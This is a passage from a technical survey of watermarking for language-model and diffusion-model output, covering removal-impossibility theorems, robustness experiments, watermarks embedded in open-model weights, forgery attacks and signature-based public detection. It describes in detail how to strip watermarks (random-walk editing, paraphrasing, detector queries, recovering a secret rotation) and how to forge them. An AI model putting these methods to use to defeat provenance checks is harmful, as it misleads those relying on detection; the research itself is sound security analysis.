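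Let ε_pos be the detector's false-positive rate. By Theorem 2, the attack succeeds with probability about (1 − ε_pos)/2 after a number of attempted changes proportional to t/ε_pert. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the success rate is about 45%.

The factor of 1/2 appears because the theorem requires good connections only among answers of at least median quality, and the marked text may fall below the median. If the connections also hold at lower quality levels, the success rate can come arbitrarily close to 1 − ε_pos.

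The theorem puts no limit on t. If the walk needs more than polynomially many steps to mix, the remover still succeeds eventually, but the attack isn't efficient. The claim that strong watermarks are impossible therefore depends on fast mixing.

### Why the walk loses the mark

The proof follows from soundness:

1. The remover starts from the marked text, which has quality q₀. It makes random changes and undoes any that lower the quality below q₀.
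2. After t steps, the text is close to a random draw from the stationary distribution π. This distribution depends on the prompt, on q₀ and on how the remover makes changes, but not on the secret key.
3. For any fixed answer y, the detector raises a false alarm with probability at most ε_pos over the choice of key. Averaging over π gives Σ π(y)·Pr[the detector flags y] ≤ ε_pos. Flagged answers are therefore only a small share of the good answers that the walk visits.
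4. The final text escapes detection with probability of at least about (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist).

Step 2 needs care because the marked text depends on the key, so its quality q₀ may too. If quality has m possible grades, the bound in step 3 rises to at most m·ε_pos. With 100 grades and a false-positive rate of one in a million, the bound is still only one in 10,000.

**Example – a million good answers**

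An answer has 20 positions, each with four possible wordings, two good and two wrong. An answer is good if all 20 wordings are good, so there are 2^20 good answers, or about a million.

For each position, the secret key designates one of the two good wordings as favoured. The marked model uses the favoured wording at every position, and the detector flags any good answer with at least 18 favoured wordings. Only 211 good answers, about one in 5,000, meet this threshold.

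Without learning which wordings the key favours, the remover repeatedly picks a random position, puts in one of the four possible wordings at random, and undoes the change if the new wording is wrong. After 200 attempts, about 100 changes have passed this check. The answer now has about 10 favoured wordings on average, and the chance that the detector still flags it is about 2 in 10,000.

### Why bounded edits are different

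The theorem is consistent with the proofs that some watermarks survive a bounded number of edits. In the example, the detector still flags a fully marked answer after any two changes, even if the adversary knows the key. The walk succeeds because it changes about ten positions.

A detector could tolerate more changes, but only by flagging more of the good answers. It would have to flag 2.1% of the good answers to tolerate any five changes, and 59% to tolerate any ten. A low false-positive rate therefore limits how far a text can be from the marked text and still be guaranteed to be detected, and the random walk goes beyond that limit.

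### The experiments of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news articles written by Llama 2 7B with three watermarks. The table shows the average z-score, which is about 0 for unmarked text.

| Watermark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Green lists (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Unigram, which uses one green list at every position | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Fixed sequence (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | 3.5 | 0.7 |

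GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, so it judged the quality nearly unchanged. These averages cover only the texts from which the attack removed the watermark.

The attack used a weaker model to change the marked text. When that model wrote whole articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text in all 40 comparisons. The attack therefore relied on the quality of the marked text and didn't just write a new text.

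### Rewriting tests since then

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) treats robustness as a frontier that depends on the type of attack, the effort allowed and how much text quality the remover must keep. Some recent schemes aim only to withstand light editing. For example, *Look It Up* (2026) tests changes to 10% of the tokens and excludes heavy paraphrasing.

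*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) compared ten watermarks under the same attacks. The table shows the share of marked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate for five of the watermarks. The marked model was Qwen2.5-14B, and the paraphrases used the stronger of two settings.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Translated to French and back |
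|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 99.3% | 88.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Aaronson's rule | 99.6% | 98.6% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Fixed sequence | 99.9% | 99.1% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 91.9% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

Unigram does well because its green list doesn't depend on earlier tokens, so changing one word doesn't affect any other position. But a list that never changes is easier for outsiders to learn. The 97.8% for the fixed sequence may be an error, because Liang and colleagues describe that scheme as more vulnerable to translation than to paraphrasing.

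Later results are worse for the watermark's owner. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, tested six schemes, including their own new green-list design. After an attack replaced 30% of eligible words with synonyms, four of the six still had detection rates above 85% on long enough texts, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. After GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts, none of the six watermarks was reliably detectable, and the detection rate for the new design fell below 10%.

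After synonym replacement, Liang and colleagues detected the fixed-sequence watermark in 99.1% of texts, but Luan and colleagues detected it in fewer than 70%. In the later study, the watermark also reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from 81% to 2%. A distortion-free watermark shouldn't do that, so the later implementation may not be a fair test of the scheme.

A smaller paraphraser can also make a watermark much harder to detect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for models that send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. After a model with 7 billion weights paraphrased the texts, the detector found the watermark in 34.9% of texts from one marked model and 57.0% from another.

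These tests used a single rewrite rather than the random walk, and they show that a remover often doesn't need the walk. Luan and colleagues did not test Unigram or SynthID-Text, so the results don't show that every watermark fails.

### Does the walk really mix?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the theorem's assumptions. They generated text with Llama 3.1 70B using each of three watermarks, two of which take account of meaning, and altered it in seven ways, from changing single words to changing whole documents.

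To test mixing, one of two answers to the same prompt was altered up to 1,000 times. A language model then had to identify which answer the altered text came from. If the walk formed by these alterations had mixed, the model could only have guessed. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the correct answer in the rest.

The walks had therefore not mixed, but the watermarks could still have been removed, because mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary. A story can keep its plot, which makes it easy to trace, while losing the excess of green tokens that the detector measures.

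The removal attacks removed 26% of the marks on average, although every text remained traceable. After people checked the quality of a sample of the successful attacks, the estimated success rate fell to 10%. The most successful combination of watermark and attack still reached 49%.

These figures partly depend on the threshold. An attack counted as successful only if the score fell to a level that about 2% of unmarked texts would exceed. A detector with a much lower false-positive rate would miss more of the altered texts. The human review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination.

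### Few good answers, or islands of them

Zhang and colleagues accept that a remover can't make random changes when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a required format. But such an answer can't carry a watermark either. They argue more generally that wherever a watermark is possible, the remover's assumption is likely to hold too, because both need many good answers.

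This argument is incomplete because a watermark needs many good answers, but those answers don't have to be connected by small changes. The model writes each answer from the beginning and can choose any of them, while the remover has to get from one to another through small changes.

**Example – a mark in the plot**

Suppose a prompt for a short story has 1,000 equally suitable plots. The key selects ten of them, and the marked model uses only those ten. The detector checks only whether a story has one of the ten plots, so its false-positive rate is 1%. Someone trying to remove the mark by changing a few words at a time can't turn one plot into another without making the story incoherent along the way. The quality check rejects the incoherent versions, so the mark remains.

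Harel-Canada and colleagues call such groups of answers "islands". A remover could move from one island to another by making larger changes or by accepting a temporary loss of quality. In the example, rewriting the story with a new plot would be enough. But the larger the change, the closer the remover comes to writing a new answer, which a weaker model may not be able to do well.

The condition is also hard to meet among the few best answers, because the theorem requires connections at every quality level above the median. A remover who accepts a small loss of quality avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues note that the definition can be relaxed to allow such a loss.

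### What judging quality costs

The theorem assumes that the remover has a perfect judge of which changes to accept. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 77%. Mistakes accumulate over a long walk because each wrongly accepted change becomes the starting point for the next.

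That judge was also too expensive to use at every step, so the removal tests relied on a weaker one. Making the changes can be slow. One tool for rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours per text.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that no judge can check every program, because deciding whether code does what a prompt requires is fundamentally hard. This protects watermarks in code less than it seems to, because a remover needs to check only one program, and some changes, such as renaming variables, preserve its behaviour without any check. The same paper reports that obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing its function, defeats watermarks that depend on short runs of tokens.

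### Do better models favour the remover?

Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to help someone removing a watermark more than the watermark's owner. They assume, without proof, that checking an answer is easier than writing one. If so, a model that writes well should also judge well. Better models should also make better changes to the text.

They add a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and a user also requires that a hash of the answer, a number between 1 and 2^256, be below 2^256/N. On average, only one good answer meets this condition. A model that follows the instruction can then give only that answer, so the answer can't carry a watermark. In practice, the user would need several attempts, because no good answer qualifies about 37% of the time.

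The models of 2023 could not compute even simple hash functions, but greater ability may not be enough. If the hash has no structure to exploit, finding the right answer takes about 10^30 attempts for a reply with 100 bits of entropy. Zhang and colleagues allow simpler hashes, which a capable model might be able to plan for.

Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that checking text is easier than writing it for language models. They suggest that models become better at writing than at criticism because their training data is mostly finished texts, with few corrected drafts. This could explain why the judges in their tests were weak, but those judges were mostly models from 2024, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

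The paraphrasing tests don't settle the question either. Luan and colleagues found that their scheme's detection rate was below 10% whether GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna did the paraphrasing, so the newer model had little room to improve on the older one. GPT-5.6 Luna is also far more capable than Qwen2.5-3B, the small model that wrote the text in other parts of the study, so someone with access to GPT-5.6 Luna could have asked it to write the whole text.

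A strong paraphraser helps someone trying to remove a watermark only if its own output is unmarked. If its provider also watermarks text, the rewritten text carries that provider's watermark instead. An attacker can avoid this by using an openly released model, which is one reason to try to embed watermarks in the weights of such models.

### Removers who can query the detector

An attacker with access to the detector can stop as soon as the watermark disappears. When Harel-Canada and colleagues used the lowest detection score from each attack instead of the final one, the success rate before human review rose from 26% to 36%.

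Such access is becoming more common. Besides Google's SynthID detector, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) cites a detection interface that Anthropic has announced for its text watermarks. Some recent designs still exclude adversaries with this access. For example, the main threat model in *ChainMark* (2026), a text scheme, assumes that the adversary can't query the detector.

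Some proofs of robustness to bounded edits hold even when the adversary can query the detector. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) proves that Christ and Gunn's codes tolerate errors that an adversary chooses after seeing earlier codewords. It also shows how to build codes that stay secure when the adversary can query the decoder, though the proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

Lin and colleagues define the corresponding property for text. An efficient adversary may query the marked model and the detector, and wins if it produces a text that contains a long enough near copy of a marked reply but escapes detection. The definition does not cover paraphrases that are not near copies.

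### A guarantee for diffusion models

Lee and Chang prove a different kind of guarantee for image generators. A diffusion model gradually turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses 16,384 numbers. An existing watermark sets their signs according to a pseudorandom codeword. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the numbers, then reads their signs.

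This mark is undetectable, but *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) showed that an adversary who knows how the detector reads the numbers can damage it more than random noise of the same size would. The paper's defence is to apply a secret rotation to the whole list of numbers. An adversary without detector access then provably can't do better than random noise.

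Lee and Chang broke this defence by querying the detector. They needed about 270 million queries and about 23 hours on five graphics processors to recover a close approximation of the rotation for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The queries don't depend on earlier answers, so an adversary could spread them over many accounts. The owner uses the same rotation for every image, so recovering it once exposes every image.

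Their own scheme adds a fresh rotation of half the numbers for each image. They prove that an efficient adversary who submits one batch of queries, and only then receives the image to attack, has at most a negligible advantage over someone who adds random noise √2 times as large.

The factor of √2 is needed because the adversary might discover which half of the space a rotation acts on and put a change of length ε entirely into that half. Random noise of length L spreads evenly, so only L²/2 of its squared length falls in each half. The noise matches the adversary's change in that half when L²/2 = ε², which gives L = √2·ε.

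The theorem compares the adversary with random noise, so it doesn't guarantee that the mark survives. In tests at the highest noise level, random noise and the earlier targeted attack each removed the mark from 8% of images. The proof covers only limited changes to the starting numbers, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which allows the remover much larger changes.

The proof also does not cover an adversary who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. Lee and Chang think such an adversary could probably recover the fixed rotation with enough queries. Limits on queries per account would slow this down but offer no cryptographic guarantee.

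Only part of this work carries over to text. Pseudorandom codes work in both settings, but text has no list of continuous numbers to rotate. Measuring change is the bigger difficulty. Large changes to a picture's starting numbers tend to alter it, so limiting the size of those changes roughly limits the loss of quality. But a paraphrase can replace most of a text's tokens and keep everything the reader cares about. Luan and colleagues note that there is no agreed formal definition of a change that preserves meaning, so they assess robustness by experiment.

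## Watermarks in the weights of open language models

A watermark added during sampling gives no protection once users have a model's weights and code, because they can delete the code that adds it or load the weights into standard software without it. The owner of an open model therefore has to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

### Noise in the output biases

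In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ and colleagues put the mark in the model's output biases. A bias is a constant that the last layer adds to a token's logit whatever the context, so a model with a vocabulary of n tokens has n of them. The scheme works as follows:

1. **Make a key.** Draw n independent numbers from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation ε. This list of noise values, Δ, is the key.
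2. **Embed.** Add Δ to the biases and release the model.
3. **Check the weights.** Subtract the original biases from the suspect's, multiply each difference by the matching entry of Δ, and add up the results. The score is about ε²n for the marked model and 0 for the original. The suspect counts as marked if its score exceeds a fixed share of ε²n and its biases lie within a set distance of the marked ones.
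4. **Check a text.** Add up the noise values of the tokens in the text, counting each distinct token once. Marked text should have a high total, because positive noise makes a token more likely.

The text check needs neither the model nor the prompt.

**Example – a text with 100 different tokens**

Let ε be 0.5. In unmarked text, the total of 100 noise values averages zero, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5, or 5. If a marked model always chose among many equally likely tokens, the noise of each chosen token would average ε², or 0.25, so the total would be about 25, five standard deviations above zero. If it always chose between two equally likely tokens, the total would be about 11.

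The scheme does not aim for undetectability. As with green lists, anyone who collects enough replies can see which tokens the model overuses.

### The geometric argument

In the removability game, the marked content is the list of biases. The adversary wins if the weight check fails and its altered biases are within a Euclidean distance of εn/√(log n) of the originals. The certificates for classifiers also use Euclidean distance.

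The original and marked biases are two points in n-dimensional space. The weight check places a boundary between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. Someone who knew the original biases could move the marked ones straight back across the boundary, with a shorter move than the one that embedded the mark.

Christ and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know which direction to move the biases in to weaken the mark. Its uncertainty about the original biases follows a normal distribution centred on the marked ones, with standard deviation ε in every direction. Moving the biases a distance L in any direction then changes the score by L times a random number with standard deviation ε, and is as likely to strengthen the mark as to weaken it.

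**Example – a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens**

With ε at 0.5, embedding moves the biases by about 0.5 × √50,000, or 112. The score starts at about 12,500. If the check requires half of that, the adversary has to lower the score by 6,250. Moving the biases by another 112 typically changes the score by only 56. The adversary has to move the biases by about 4,000, or 36 times as far as the owner did, for even a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing the mark.

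In general, embedding the watermark moves the biases by a distance of order √n, while removing it with more than a negligible chance of success requires moving them by a distance of order n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000, the second distance is roughly 60 times the first, ignoring constants.

The proof that the weight check is sound mistakenly uses about ε²n² for the squared length of the noise, which is actually about ε²n. With the proof's distance limit, the check in the example would flag some biases 10,000 away from the original about 10% of the time. That distance is an average difference of about 45 per bias, so the mistake should not affect realistic models. A tighter distance limit would repair the theorem.

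### What the attacker may know

The assumption about the adversary's uncertainty can hold only approximately, because adding independent noise makes the marked biases more spread out than the originals, but a belief centred on the marked biases would require the originals to be more spread out. The assumption is a fair approximation only if the adversary began with far more uncertainty about each bias than ε.

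An adversary who can guess the typical original bias to within about ε can attack the watermark simply by setting every bias to that value. The resulting model is about as close to the original as the marked model is, and its biases don't depend on the key. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *OpenMarkX*. The standard software for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models has no output biases, so the owner would have to add them. An attacker who noticed the added biases could delete them and restore the original model exactly.

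Distance is also an unreliable measure of quality. Adding the same constant to every bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the example, adding 100 to each bias moves the bias vector by about 22,400. Under the theorem, this counts as a severe loss of quality, but the model writes exactly as before. It also fails the weight check, which the owner can prevent by subtracting the average bias before checking. The added constant does not affect the text check.

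### The guarantee for text

Under a separate theorem, a model's text will still almost certainly carry the mark after an adversary changes the biases, provided three conditions hold. The text must have enough distinct tokens, a constant share of them must come from choices between roughly equally likely tokens, and the altered model's probabilities must stay close to the original's. Abdalla and Vershynin call the supporting argument "partially rigorous" and consider some of these conditions hard to verify.

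The theorem also conflicts with its own assumption about the adversary. If the adversary's uncertainty is centred on the marked biases, it has no information about whether a token's noise is positive or negative. Its altered model depends only on what it knows, and generating text adds only fresh random draws, so the tokens would be independent of the key and the total would average zero, as in unmarked text.

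The proof reaches the opposite conclusion through an invalid step. It replaces a factor in a sum with that factor's largest possible value and treats the result as an upper bound. This raises the terms for tokens with positive noise but lowers those for tokens with negative noise, so the bound does not hold.

The text check works in practice because the original model wrote sensible text, and the marked model departs from it in a way the key predicts. An attacker who knows what sensible text looks like knows more than the assumption allows. Without learning the key, they could refit the biases on a large sample of ordinary text, which would make overused tokens less likely. Christ and colleagues did not test this attack. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) note that other researchers have reverse-engineered fixed green lists, which this mark resembles.

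The text proof covers only changes to the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the result to learn how to change the biases, and they leave a proof to future work. Several common changes therefore fall outside it:

- fine-tuning the other layers on new data
- merging the model with another one by averaging their weights
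- pruning, which sets some weights to zero
- training a new model on the marked model's text.

Paraphrasing the text afterwards is also outside the proof, and the impossibility theorem in the previous section applies to it.

### The OPT experiments

Christ and colleagues tested the watermark on two open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens, and the researchers counted only replies with at least 20 distinct tokens. On the smaller model, the text check detected at least 80% of watermarked replies when ε was 0.5 or more. The tests used false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Counting the tokens with positive noise, as a green-list detector does, worked much less well.

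To simulate removal, they added fresh random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B. Another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rated the text's quality out of 100, and unmarked text scored about 60.

- With noise as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80% when ε was at least 0.6.
- With noise twice as strong, quality fell to 0 when ε was 1, and the check still found at least 50% of replies.
- With noise five times as strong, quality was close to 0 when ε was at least 0.6. Most replies became so repetitive that they had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, so detection failed.

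Christ and colleagues conclude that their strongest attack lowered detection to 50% only when it reduced quality to 0 out of 100. But all these attacks moved the biases in random directions, and the geometric argument already implies that such attacks will be ineffective. An attack that used ordinary text to choose the direction would be a more demanding test.

The theorem guarantees little at these lengths, even if its proof can be repaired. Christ and colleagues estimate that the chance of missing a marked text is at most e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. When ε is 0.3, this bound is weak until T reaches about 125, and most of their replies had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

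### Fresh noise for every token

Abdalla and Vershynin, whose scheme for closed models recolours the vocabulary at every position, also propose one for open models. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to the logits, drawn afresh for every token. It also shifts the logits of k secretly chosen tokens by a small amount, either all up or all down depending on a coin flip. The key is the list of noise values, and the detector averages the values for the tokens in the text.

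The security argument relies on *sparse mean estimation*, which here means finding the shift hidden in the N noisy lists of logits an attacker sees. An attacker with unlimited computing power can do this with a number of lists roughly proportional to k. An efficient algorithm needs about k² lists, under a conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random graphs. Abdalla and Vershynin choose k so that N falls between these two numbers.

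They conclude that any bell curve the attacker can efficiently learn will differ from the true distribution of marked logits by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard formula gives a difference of about 0.2 for two bell curves whose centres are half a standard deviation apart.

Whichever figure is right, it doesn't establish that the mark is unremovable. The detector checks for the noise, but the hard problem only makes the shift hard to find, so an attacker may still be able to undo the noise without finding the shift.

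The scheme also doesn't suit openly released weights, because its noise changes with every token and so must be added during sampling, where a user with the code can leave it out. It would work better where a provider runs the model and shows users the marked probabilities. Even then, a user who could request the same context 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the logits and make the noise ten times smaller.

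The guarantees for detection and unremovability also apply to different lengths of text. Suppose ε is 0.5, the highest value the theorem allows, and the most likely token has a probability of 50% on average. With a false-alarm limit of 1 in 90,000, the theorem guarantees detection only for texts of more than 500 million tokens. The unremovability result requires the text to have far fewer tokens than the model's vocabulary, which means well below 50,000 for a typical model. Detection may work on much shorter texts, because the proof uses conservative constants, but Abdalla and Vershynin report no experiments.

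They explicitly replace undetectability with unremovability in this setting. The noise distorts the text even when averaged over keys. For example, with ε at 0.5, a token with a 90% probability against a single alternative would average about 88%.

### Training a model on marked text

Other researchers have relied on experiments. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a student model to imitate a teacher model that uses a sampling mark. The student either learns to match the teacher's marked probabilities or trains on 640,000 marked texts. It then produces marked text under ordinary sampling, which the owner can check with the teacher's detector.

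The students learned the more distorting versions of all three marks tested: green lists, Aaronson's rule and the fixed sequence of Kuditipudi and colleagues. The typical marked text had a p-value below 0.0001. Less distorting versions were harder to learn and needed more training data. This makes undetectability harder to achieve, since less distorting marks also tend to be harder to notice. Xue and colleagues found that a green list chosen by the previous two tokens was barely learnable. The detector ranked a student's text above an unmarked one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

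Gu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on normal text removes the learned mark. Later schemes try to fix this.

### OpenStamp

OpenStamp, by Bakshi and colleagues, changes the last layer without training the rest of the model. This layer multiplies the model's internal summary of the context by a large matrix to produce the logits. OpenStamp adds a second matrix of the same shape, which favours one of 254 green lists depending on the meaning of the context. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to get the same list. The owner adds the two matrices together before release, so an attacker has no separate part to delete.

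The detector calculates how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the original. The original last layer must therefore stay private, and the method can't protect a model that is already public.

The table shows the share of texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate on Llama 2 7B. GaussMark adds Gaussian noise to weights in an inner layer. "Instruction-tuned" means that the researchers trained the marked model further to follow instructions.

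| Mark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Instruction-tuned, news text | Instruction-tuned, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned green lists | 98.6% | 60.2% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Christ and colleagues | 99.4% | 72.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 90.7% | 100% | 69.9% |

The mark by Christ and colleagues performs well despite the problems with its proof. Bakshi and colleagues tested a strong version of it, with ε at 0.8. When they matched the marks for text quality, the detection rate on unaltered texts was about 87% for this mark and at least 99.9% for OpenStamp. On Mistral 7B, OpenStamp's lead after paraphrasing was smaller, at 79.1% to 71.5%. OpenStamp's detection rate on answers fell to 45.4%, compared with 58.9% for the mark by Christ and colleagues.

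All four marks faded when the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 60 million tokens of web text, although OpenStamp's lasted longest. The researchers also replaced the last layer with random values and retrained it, but the model was still almost unusable after 800 million tokens. An attacker would have little reason to replace the layer, because fine-tuning can start from the marked one.

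OpenStamp's mark is not undetectable either. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another model, rose by between 15% and 48% on four further models. The false-positive rate has no theoretical guarantee. The detector's score on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so the owner has to set the threshold by testing.

### OpenMarkX

OpenMarkX, updated in 2026, is a platform for testing watermarks in open models that includes a new scheme, OpenMark. In OpenMark, Xue and colleagues train the language model together with a small network that scores each possible next token from the previous ten words, so that the watermark can adapt to patterns the model can learn. The owner keeps the small network as the detector. Training also searches for the weight changes that would erase the watermark fastest and makes the model less sensitive to them.

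The table compares OpenMark with learned green lists on Llama 3 8B, at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Change | Learned green lists | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 12% | 28% |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 43% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 8% | 17% |
| One paraphrase | 25% | 32% |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 12% | 17% |

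OpenMark does better in every row, but an owner would still fail to detect the watermark in most texts after any of these changes. The merging test is harsher than many real cases, because the owner is supposed to keep the original model private. The fine-tuning tests are more realistic, since people often fine-tune open models.

More training makes the mark last longer but somewhat lowers the quality of the text. When Xue and colleagues raised the amount of training text from 64 million to 160 million tokens, detection after 1,500 steps rose from 37% to 72%, at a 5% false-positive rate. Perplexity rose from 4.2 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. Because this distortion is measurable, OpenMark also lacks undetectability, and Xue and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that an attacker can't learn the scoring network.

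The paraphrasing results for OpenStamp and OpenMark are not directly comparable because the two studies used different models and paraphrasers. The detection rate for learned green lists after one paraphrase was 60% in one study and 25% in the other.

Xue and colleagues provide the better evidence on uniqueness. They marked three models independently and ran each detector on all three. The detectors flagged 90.9% to 92.2% of texts from their own models and 0.4% to 1.3% of texts from the other two. With the threshold set on human-written web text, the false-positive rate was 1.06% on other human text and 1.28% on text from the original unmarked model.

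## Signed text watermarks and false claims of origin

Soundness protects only text written independently of the key. It does not stop *spoofing*, in which someone who has studied marked replies puts the mark on text the model never wrote. Similarly, a dishonest accuser may claim someone else's classifier as their own.

Lin and colleagues also question whether honest writing will stay independent of the key. As people read more machine-written text, their own writing may start to correlate with it.

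### Edits that keep the mark and change the meaning

A watermark that survives small edits also survives those that make the text false. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) gives the example of a watermarked reply stating that Alan Turing was born in 1912. An attacker changes the year to 1950 and alters a few other facts. The false version gets the same score as the original, 5.98, well above the detection threshold of 4.

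With green lists, a token's colour depends on that token and the one before it, so replacing one token changes at most two colours. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, marked texts scored 8.4 on average, and the most damaging single replacement would lower that only to 8.1.

Pang also asked GPT-4 to make marked texts inaccurate by changing one or two words in each. More than nine in ten still passed the watermark check, and most of those that people read were fluent but inaccurate. Pang concludes that a robust mark alone cannot prove that a text is authentic.

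A forger may be able to mislead readers without editing the watermarked text. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks ChatGPT how to cook a steak and what to do when a pet has died. If someone publishes the cooking advice as the answer to the question about the pet, the watermark is still genuine, even though ChatGPT didn't give that answer to that question.

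### Copying a statistical mark

A forger can also learn the pattern and write new text that follows it. This can even happen by accident. Gu and colleagues trained student models on marked text, and the teacher's detector flags the text those students write.

Attackers can also forge a watermark deliberately. Pang tested an attack that infers green lists from a large sample of marked text, and it usually succeeded when the owner used a single key. Using several keys stopped nearly all the forgeries but made the watermark easier to remove, because an attacker can repeat a prompt and average out the differences between keys.

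Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, studied an attacker who reads a provider's published design before choosing a method. The attacker forges watermarks that survive rewording and erases those that are hard to learn. This attacker defeated every existing watermark in the comparison.

Access to a detector can help a forger as well. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that forgery became much easier when the detector returned a score for each token, while forgeries almost never succeeded when it returned only yes or no. Most providers keep their detectors private.

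### Digital signatures

When a watermark's detector is private, only the model's owner can test text for the watermark. Fairoze and colleagues describe two problems with this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. Someone who wants to know whether a machine wrote their medical summary may not want to send it to the owner. And if a court is deciding whether a company's model produced a harmful text, the company should not run the test. Publishing the key of a statistical watermark would solve both problems, but anyone could then use the key to add the watermark to any text.

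A digital signature scheme separates checking from signing. It has three algorithms:

- **Generate** creates a private signing key and a public verification key.
- **Sign** uses the signing key to compute a string, the signature, from a message.
- **Verify** uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message.

In the security game, the attacker has the public key and can request signatures on any messages. It wins by producing a valid signature on a message it never submitted. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning. An ordinary signature covers the exact message, so changing a single comma makes the signature invalid.

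### A watermark that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the text itself:

1. The model writes a stretch of ℓ tokens as usual.
2. The sampler hashes the stretch and signs the hash.
3. It adds error-correcting redundancy to the signature and masks the result with a second hash of the stretch, so that the bits look random.
4. It hides one bit in each of the following stretches of ℓ tokens. It draws a candidate stretch, hashes it to a single bit, and redraws until the bit is correct. This takes two attempts on average.

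Anyone with the public key can recompute the hashes, read the hidden bits and verify the signature without the model, the prompt or any secret. In tests, checking a text took about 0.01 seconds when the starting position of the signature was known.

Redrawing doesn't help when the next word is almost certain, as "Rex" is after "Tyrannosaurus". The sampler then accepts a wrong bit, and the error-correcting code can repair a few such errors.

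The proof assumes that the hash functions are perfectly random and that each stretch of ℓ tokens has at least α bits of *min-entropy*, meaning no possible continuation of that length has a probability above 2^-α. Under these assumptions, someone without the public key can distinguish marked text from unmarked text only with an advantage over guessing that shrinks exponentially as α grows.

**Example – how long a signed text has to be**

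The researchers used stretches of text as short as 16 characters and hid at least 328 bits. With those minimums and one bit per stretch, a signed stretch and its signature take up about 5,300 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens.

Sixteen characters is about three words, so if ordinary text has about one bit of entropy per word, α is only about 3. The proof then allows the hash to favour one bit value by 80% to 20%, which an outsider could notice. If α were 40, the imbalance would be at most a few in a million, but the signature would take up about 13,000 words.

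A user can remove the mark by changing one word in every few hundred tokens. The theorem guarantees detection only if the text still contains an unaltered run twice as long as a signed stretch and its signature combined, or about 2,000 tokens in the example. Changing one character in the signed stretch invalidates the signature. A change after that stretch scrambles the later hidden bits, because each hash also covers the text before it.

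Fairoze and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a forgery must share one exact run of ℓ tokens with a genuine reply. This is weaker than their claim that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine marked text. In the example, the run is 16 characters out of 5,300, or 0.3%. The signature covers only that run, and someone with the public key could hide the same signature again in different text. Signing a longer stretch would strengthen the guarantee, and they note that their scheme allows this.

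### Signatures that tolerate small changes

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) attributes this fragility to the use of ordinary signatures and conjectures that more tolerant signatures are possible. Lin and colleagues constructed one two months later, in February 2026.

Their definitions of robustness and unforgeability use the same rule for when two texts are close. In the main version, two strings of equal length are close if they differ in at most a fraction δ of their bits. Robustness requires the detector to accept any text containing a long enough stretch that is close to part of a marked reply the attacker saw. Unforgeability requires it to accept *only* such texts.

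A robust signature relies on a *property-preserving hash* of the text, which is shorter than the text but is enough to check whether another text is close to the original. The signer signs this hash with an ordinary signature, and the hash and ordinary signature together form the robust signature. The verifier checks that the ordinary signature is valid and uses the hash to check that the candidate text is close to the original.

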